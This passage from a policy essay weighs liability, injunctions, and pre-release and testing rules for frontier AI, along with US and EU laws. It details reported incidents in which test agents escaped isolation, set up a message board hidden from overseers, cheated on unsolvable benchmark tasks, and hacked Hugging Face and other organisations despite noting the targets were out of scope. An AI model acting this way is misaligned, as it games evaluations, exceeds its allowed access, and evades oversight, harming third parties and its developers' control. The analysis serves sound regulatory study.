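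Compulsory insurance might solve the problem of companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. Few would buy enough cover voluntarily, because most of the premium would protect other people. The company in the example would pay a premium of about $1 billion to insure against the full $100 billion, but its own expected payment without insurance is only $0.2 billion. If the law required full cover, the $500 million safeguard would cut a fair premium by $900 million, so the company would buy the safeguard.

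This works only if the insurer can see the safeguard and judge whether it is any good. If careful and careless companies pay the same premium, a company gains nothing by being careful, and once insured it no longer has even its own $20 billion at stake. Insurers would need the kind of access to models and test results that a regulator would want.

An alternative is to require companies to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might do. Shavell (2005) analysed both requirements and cites existing laws on driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking. For frontier AI, an asset requirement of $100 billion would exclude nearly everyone, including careful start-ups, and produce the concentration of power that Howard feared.

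Insurers also have limited money. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against Anthropic and four other developers, cites the warning. Compulsory insurance could make companies more careful about a break-in at a hospital, and perhaps about a disaster costing a few billion dollars. But it can't cover losses larger than insurers can pay, or compensate anyone after human extinction.

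### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm from a defect. The victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

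The directive protects individuals and covers death, injury and damage to their property or private data. The hospital could not use it to recover the cost of three days without an appointment system. A patient whose condition worsened during the delay might have a claim against the coding company if she could show that the agent was defective. The company would have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove that defence. Where the defence remains, the victims of Kovac's unforeseen hazards may receive no compensation.

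A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for people with fault-based claims to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and to show that a company's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore remain mostly a matter of national law.

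U.S. courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot is a product. Survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and victims' families are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

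In California, a company that develops an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to a legal complaint described in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The coding company therefore could not defend itself by arguing that its agent acted autonomously. The hospital would still have to prove the rest of its case, including that the company was at fault if the claim required it.

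Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 take opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about their models.

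### Asking a court to act before the harm

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building more powerful systems. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reported that they requested two injunctions. The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. The second would prevent AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. This would significantly restrict how the companies use AI internally, which ordinary liability barely affects.

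The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices generally and does not mention AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they list five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors, which in turn build their own) and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an interference with the community's health, safety or property. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, this claim covers both past incidents and potential future harm.

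Nobody can sue as the victim of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the groups say they have already been injured by having to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders to show how large the threat is. Their complaint quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such statements show that an executive took the danger seriously, but not that his estimate was right. Executives may become less willing to make them if courts start to treat them as admissions.

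An injunction would avoid the problem of companies that can't pay damages, because it would take effect before the harm occurred. But a judge would have to do a regulator's job without technical staff, deciding, for example, whether a new model that was better at mathematics but worse at hacking was "more capable" than the old one. The founder of Irreplaceable Education Fund, one of the plaintiffs, seems to recognise the difficulty. He said a suspension would have to define the forbidden work and how to verify compliance, which would require government inspections, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*. The plaintiffs also want Congress to adopt federal safety standards and strict liability.

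The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, and no defendant had filed a response. Bot Mutiny also mentioned a separate lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division had illegally agreed to slow AI development. A company could therefore be sued both for moving too fast and for agreeing with its rivals to slow down.

State governments have made similar requests. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The state's attorney general argued that the company could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Eight other states sued in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties. They also want an order, largely unrelated to the injuries that led to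 the lawsuits, barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 16 November with a suit over the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company. He too alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants injunctions, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would be at most $200,000 per defendant, which would hardly deter a company of that size. A court might count far more violations, and the claim on profits could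 be worth much more, but the injunctions are what could change how OpenAI develops its models.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it wanted to work with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This answer is convenient for a defendant, but lawsuits do have a real weakness here, because an order against OpenAI would not bind a rival with the same problem. A general rule would bind both.

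## The case for rules before release

The best-known argument for general rules on developing frontier models is three years older than the break-in that led to California's lawsuit.

### What use-based rules would miss

The argument comes from *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) that Howard attacked. They accepted that rules for particular sectors are useful, but thought these would leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed. They gave three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to keep a released model from doing harm, and models spread quickly.

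Developers can predict fairly well how a model's overall error rate will fall as they add computing power and data, but they are much worse at predicting particular skills. As language models grew, they seemed to suddenly acquire some abilities, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers doubt that these jumps are real, but the case for rules before release doesn't depend on them, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task and users keep finding ways to get more out of it after release. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, turned out to improve its answers. A legislature that regulates only particular uses of AI, such as hiring and medicine, may therefore miss a dangerous ability that nobody expected.

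Safeguards are unreliable too. Users keep finding wordings that get past a model's refusals, and a developer can't design a safeguard against an ability it doesn't know the model has.

Models spread because they cost far less to run than to train. In 2023 the most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to create, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. In February of that year Meta offered researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted copies online in breach of Meta's terms. Even when a company doesn't release its model, rivals commonly match the results within a year or two. A dangerous model may therefore reach people who ignore rules on use, like the hospital's attacker. Thieves can also steal a model before its release.

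Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted the law to apply during development as well as afterwards. Developers would test a model for dangerous abilities, test how well people could control it, let outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. After release, they would keep watching for new dangers.

Several of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which does not ease Howard's fear that such rules suit the largest companies. Much of the case was also a forecast. According to the paper, the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety.

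In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin go further, arguing for regulating AI as a technology, from the research stage onward, as well as regulating its applications. They begin with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which researchers asked a Meta model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 retraining the model, which had cost an estimated $5 million to train, and it answered. Arbel and colleagues concede that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, but they worry about how cheaply anyone could remove the safeguard.

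They argue that existing legal doctrines suit AI badly. Models learn skills nobody programmed, their makers can't follow their inner workings, copying them is cheap, and they increasingly act on their own. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such systems respect human values while pursuing a goal. The three professors favour precaution because both the benefits and the harms are uncertain, and the worst harms could affect a whole society.

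Their list of risks ranges from biased decisions through unemployment to human extinction, and no single kind of rule can address them all. Tests on an unreleased model may show that it is good at breaking into networks, but they won't show how many clerks will lose their jobs. The argument for precaution at the research stage is strongest for dangers that exist before the model is released.

### Harm before any release

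Pre-release rules do not cover models that a company never plans to release. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect this gap to grow. Developers will probably be the first and most skilled users of their own models. The models they use internally will usually be more capable than anything the public can buy, and may run with fewer safeguards, especially when the company is testing for dangerous abilities. If AI also speeds up the companies' own research, outsiders will know less and less about the strongest systems.

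In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the clearest example so far, and the two lawyers were writing within weeks of it.

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In many of the training exercises it had not allowed agents to use the internet or communicate with one another, but they found ways to do both. One team noticed this in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that testing did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff closed the gaps they knew about and tests resumed, but OpenAI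 says the leaders handling the problem did not know the agents had built themselves a message board.

The break-in happened during tests of how well the models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran these tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them communicated on a new message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

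Many of these agents were working on tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had already found a way to generate the required answers by cheating. But they had read a published paper about the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was probably outside the scope of their task, but continued.

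The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) notes that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to have been connected with the tests. Hugging Face told The Record that it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that other companies rely on. Nobody was injured, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. The outcome was mild for such a deep intrusion, apparently more because of what the agents were looking for than because of any barrier in their way.

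Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, after agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

For the METR report, two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that AI agents had to do much of the reading, and the investigators describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material, though METR says the report discloses any important removals. The counts are therefore estimates. The basic sequence of events is better supported, because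 Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently and OpenAI's own account is embarrassing to OpenAI.

### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, and it found that its models had entered the production systems of three outside organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed, according to Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left some test environments connected. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports a fourth Anthropic case and says that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May. It also says that OpenAI's agents broke into a nonpublic Medicare portal run by the Australian government and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. Meta has also said that a model hacked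 real systems before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

According to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, some models broke through the isolation around them, while others used a connection that somebody had left open. An inspection before the test could catch an open connection, but it might well miss a flaw that no human knew about. A company therefore also needs to watch the agents while they run and be ready to stop them.

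The argument for regulating developers fits a case from October less well. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that an AI hacking tool called ARTEX got out of a test and took customer data from WorkOS, an American technology company. The data included names, email addresses, phone numbers and parts of sales conversations. An employee noticed five days after the first confirmed access. A security researcher had been running the test, and later came forward, called it an accident and claimed to have deleted the data.

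More customers seem to have lost data in this case than at Hugging Face, yet a rule for frontier developers would not have applied to the researcher. A rule for everyone who tests hacking tools would have applied, but no regulator could inspect them all. Better security at WorkOS, which had left an old internal application reachable from the internet, might have done more good. Howard had this kind of weakness in mind when he proposed protecting the targets.

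### Whether existing law was enough

Hacking was already a crime, but liability under the main American law against it, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on what a person intended. Cohen and colleagues, whose law firm advises clients facing such cases, argue that a company could be reckless under one of the Act's provisions if it turned off a hacking model's safeguards and ran the model with some route to the outside world. But the provision, as they quote it, covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. A prosecutor would still have to explain who at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face. No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks in.

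Schneier, a security expert, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, and how its case differs from that of the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. An appeals court upheld the conviction of the worm's author in 1991. One difference is that Morris put his program on the network deliberately, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents off it. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says the computer-crime law of 1990 may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that later causes harm.

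Hugging Face could probably sue for its losses. The American computer-crime law lets victims do so, and an ordinary negligence claim is also possible. Product liability is a poor fit because OpenAI had not sold the model to anyone. Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, lists internal deployment among the limits on the scope of product liability.

But a right to sue achieves little if the victim doesn't use it. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered didn't know about it until Anthropic looked. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI's team, and that OpenAI enrolled his company in a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models for defence. Even a successful claim would recover only modest losses, too little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. Shavell's reasons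 for adding regulation to liability apply here almost exactly.

California is suing to make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its tests, and it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, Smalley reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). If that is true, officials would have learned more from a rule requiring OpenAI to report incidents as they happened than they did from an investigation.

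Some rules on development would not have helped. A requirement for approval before release would not have applied to the model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The Next Web makes the same point about the EU's duty to report serious incidents, which begins once a model is on the market. A law requiring companies to test for dangerous abilities would not have prevented the attack either, because OpenAI was running such a test. A law that required more of these tests without requiring companies to contain them could make accidents like this one more common.

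A duty to stop when agents leave their test environment would have had a much better chance. OpenAI had that signal in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and now accepts that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". But requiring OpenAI only to close the gap before restarting would not have been enough. It did that in July, and agents were back on the internet the day it finished rebuilding the affected service. The rule would have to require the company to find out what the agents had been doing, and perhaps to satisfy an outsider before restarting.

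Klonick, a law professor, proposes something close to this: independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, security standards for internal tests of hacking ability, mandatory incident reports, and liability to third parties. She observes that these proposals depend on thinking that AI companies are ordinary firms that sometimes cut corners, not on believing that models are about to go rogue.

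### Judging a model apart from its uses

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why tests on an unreleased model can mislead. Testers can check a program that predicts loan repayment against what borrowers actually did. With a general-purpose model, they measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that look little like the work people will give it. Customers then retrain the model, write their own instructions for it and build it into other products, all of which can change its behaviour. A law that relies on tests before release "may misdiagnose where and how harms actually materialize".

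Anderljung and colleagues conceded much of this in 2023. They wrote that whether a model's behavior is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development.

OpenAI's later experiments support the objection. CyberScoop reports that the company found its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and the result makes its own product look safer. If it is roughly right, a regulator who judged ChatGPT by how the bare model behaved in July would have badly overestimated the danger to customers. But looking only at ChatGPT would have missed the danger to Hugging Face, which arose in OpenAI's own laboratory. The importance of context is therefore a reason to regulate internal testing as a separate use,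 with the developer as the user.

Wang and colleagues also fear that companies will design their way around rules aimed at a technology. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique for altering DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. Wang and colleagues would accept rules tied to a model's technical properties only as a last resort, when rules on uses are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and the rule's benefits exceed its harms.

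A rule requiring companies to contain their tests comes close to meeting these conditions. It could apply to the activity of running agents that can attack computers, however they were built, so it wouldn't need to mention any technical property. Severity is the least certain condition, because the damage in July was small. A licence that depended on a model's test scores would meet the conditions less easily, because somebody would first have to show that the scores predict harm.

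### Collingridge's dilemma

Reed advised waiting partly because people knew so little about AI in 2018. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change its course easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

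In 2023 legislators could only guess what might go wrong inside an AI company. They now have published accounts of agents leaving their test environments at several companies, with dates, causes and missed warnings. Those accounts are enough to write rules on isolating agents, monitoring them and halting a test. But no one can learn from them which abilities will turn out to be catastrophic or which test results should keep a model off the market, so the case for caution about early rules on those questions is as strong as it was in 2023.

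The incidents are also a reason to introduce rules on testing early. OpenAI could still stop the tests and lock away the model once it knew what was happening, but it found out nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began. It expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. A government can inspect a handful of laboratories today, but it will have much less power over thousands of people running hacking agents on their own machines. The WorkOS case suggests that some people have already started doing this.

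Klonick cautions that rules become entrenched just as technologies do. Most people agree that the cookie notices on websites achieve little, but replacing them has proved far harder than starting afresh would have been. Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Arnold and Llerena suggest one way to follow it. They would give an agency narrow authority to change what companies must report as it learns which incidents matter, so that it could fix a bad first guess without new legislation.

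## Laws that supervise developers, and what triggers them

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, already gives an agency a power much like the one Arnold and Llerena suggest. It lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services add to what AI developers have to report. California and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. These laws allow companies to train powerful models, but require them to explain how they manage the dangers and to tell officials when something goes seriously wrong.

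### What the state laws require

California's law, SB 53, came first, and the other two states copied most of its definitions. All three laws deal with catastrophic risk. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risk from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

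A large developer has to publish a document, called a frontier AI framework, that describes how it tests for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company chooses its own tests and safeguards, rather than the state, but it then has to follow them. A company that promises to test every new model for hacking ability before its engineers start using it breaks the law if it skips a test. A company that made a vaguer promise would not, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. New York tries to counter this by requiring companies to describe their methods "in detail".

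The framework must also cover internal deployment. If the company with the coding agent is large enough for SB 53 to apply, it must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of the agent, including the risk that the agent gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. Officials could therefore learn something about the agent during the four months before its release, but they would be reading the company's own summary, and SB 53 gives them no power to inspect the agent.

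California requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, while New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. These laws define an incident narrowly, so they don't require a company to report that thieves have copied its frontier model unless the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe.

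The definition probably doesn't cover the July break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only clause that might apply concerns a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did get around its controls, and the test they were taking was meant to test hacking, not provoke deception. But OpenAI could still argue that agents who find a way onto the internet haven't deceived anyone, or that agents trying to understand a scoring program posed no risk of catastrophe. A regulator would surely want to hear about such an incident, so the definition looks too narrow for its purpose.

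California and Illinois also protect employees who warn officials of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. In California, an employee who sues her company for punishing her must show that her warning contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the warning. A large developer must also let employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its investigation. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

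Only Illinois requires an audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This is a firmer right than METR's investigators had at OpenAI, though the developer can still ban copying and make the auditor work on its premises.

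Under SB 315, an auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, chiefly whether it has published a suitable framework and followed it. The law doesn't require her to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, so she could approve a company that faithfully carried out a weak framework. She must also assess the company's internal controls, however, and might well notice if nobody had the authority to stop a test after an alarm.

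### The four laws compared

The EU's rules have two tiers. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the duties in each. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Free open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties.

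Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models of the day. Their makers must keep them secure, report serious incidents, and test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model, according to the text in Prighter's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. This goes further than the state laws, which mostly let a company decide what to promise in its framework, because a company that follows a weak plan may still break EU law.

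| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Any general-purpose model for the basic duties; more than 10²⁵ training operations, or a European Commission decision, for the stricter ones | Document the model; in the stricter tier, also test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
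| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Publish and follow a detailed framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours; register with the state every two years | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
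| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; hire an auditor every year; report critical incidents within 72 hours; register every year; protect whistleblowers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without registering. Registration is less demanding than a licence, because the company only has to pay its share of the running costs and supply names, addresses, owners and contacts. Neither law lets the state refuse registration because a model seems dangerous.

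For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or about 26 minutes of sales. The EU could fine the same company up to 3% of its turnover, or $600 million, if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A company that saved $5 million by skipping a safety test would still save money after paying California's fine, unless the publicity drove customers away. California's and New York's penalty clauses also cover only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report critical incidents too, but those clauses set no fine for failing to report.

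Even a large fine achieves little if companies can't tell when the duty applies. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU's reporting duty depends on an uncertain definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the break-in at the Australian health portal. The institute suggests that the duty's unclear scope may be part of the reason. It recommends interpreting the duty in light of its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

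### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier law, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, was considerably stricter. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a later amendment limited it to those whose training computation cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe its two main parts. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to submit plans for testing it and reducing the risk of critical harms, such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million. They would also have had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid those harms, and the attorney general could have sought damages afterwards if they failed.

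The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it targeted the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He wrote in his veto message that "proactive guardrails should be implemented", but that any solution should rest on empirical analysis of where AI was heading (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

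Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener's SB 53 put the report's recommendations into law. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

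SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom's objection about size still applies. The main change was to drop the duty of reasonable care for companies above the threshold, along with the damages for breaching it. All that remains of the duty is a statement in the law's introductory findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A developer that follows its framework, reports honestly and still causes a disaster may have complied fully with SB 53, though its victims could sue under ordinary law.

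A crude threshold is easier to defend when the duties are light. If SB 53 covers a harmless model by mistake, the company does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas under SB 1047 it would also have faced a new claim for damages. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment while giving the state information about risks. But the lighter duties don't address Newsom's other worry, because a dangerous model below the threshold escapes SB 53 just as it would have escaped SB 1047.

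### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers wanted to identify frontier models before anyone knew what those models could do, so they chose a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model, and developers can estimate it in advance. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per adjustable number in the model for each text fragment it learns from. A model with 500 billion adjustable numbers, trained on 10 trillion text fragments, would need 6 × 500 billion × 10 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁵, operations. This is above the EU's threshold but below the American states'.

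The threshold also exempts most small developers. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and 289 days to reach 10²⁶. Few universities or start-ups can afford that much computing, so officials can ignore almost everyone who trains a model.

The specific thresholds have a weaker justification. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations especially likely to be catastrophic. Most of SB 1047's supporters saw that number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4 (2023). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise explains that the EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models.

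In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded California's threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major developers to cross the threshold soon. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it. Yet the US government's AI testing centre had found them far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and to users trying to get around their safeguards.

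### Why the count is a poor measure of danger

OpenAI released the first of its o1 models in September 2024, the same month SB 1047 was vetoed. These models work through a problem before answering and tend to do better when they have more time. Other leading developers soon adopted the same approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that o1-mini, a much smaller version, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

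None of the thresholds count inference computation, which is the computation a model uses while working on a task. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a customer lets it work a hundred times longer than usual on finding a weakness in hospital software. The model may find one it would otherwise have missed, but the American laws still don't cover it because its training total hasn't changed. Running many copies of a model can also achieve more than running one, without changing the training total. Hundreds of agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, for example.

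Even training computation is hard to define. In a hypothetical example, a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's main training and 2 × 10²⁵ for later training by trial and reward. It uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to have an older model write practice problems for the new one. If the computation for the practice problems counts, the total is 11 × 10²⁵, which is above California's threshold. Otherwise it is 9 × 10²⁵, which is below. SB 53 includes the later training but doesn't mention the computation that produces training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs and about models that keep learning after release. They warn that states with identical thresholds could answer these questions differently, and that companies might arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

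Automated research makes the problem worse. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a training method that gives its successor the same abilities with a tenth of the computation. The successor might fall below the threshold just when officials would most want a report, because AI had begun to speed up its own development.

As computing gets cheaper, unremarkable models will pass 10²⁶ operations, and officials may waste time on them. The EU can deal with this problem, and with dangerous models that fall below the threshold, more easily than California can. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can place a model below 10²⁵ operations in the stricter tier if its abilities or impact justify it, and can also change the threshold. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027. SB 53 directs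 the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can check, and that developers can apply before training begins. These aims are sensible, but they favour an operation count over any careful measure of danger.

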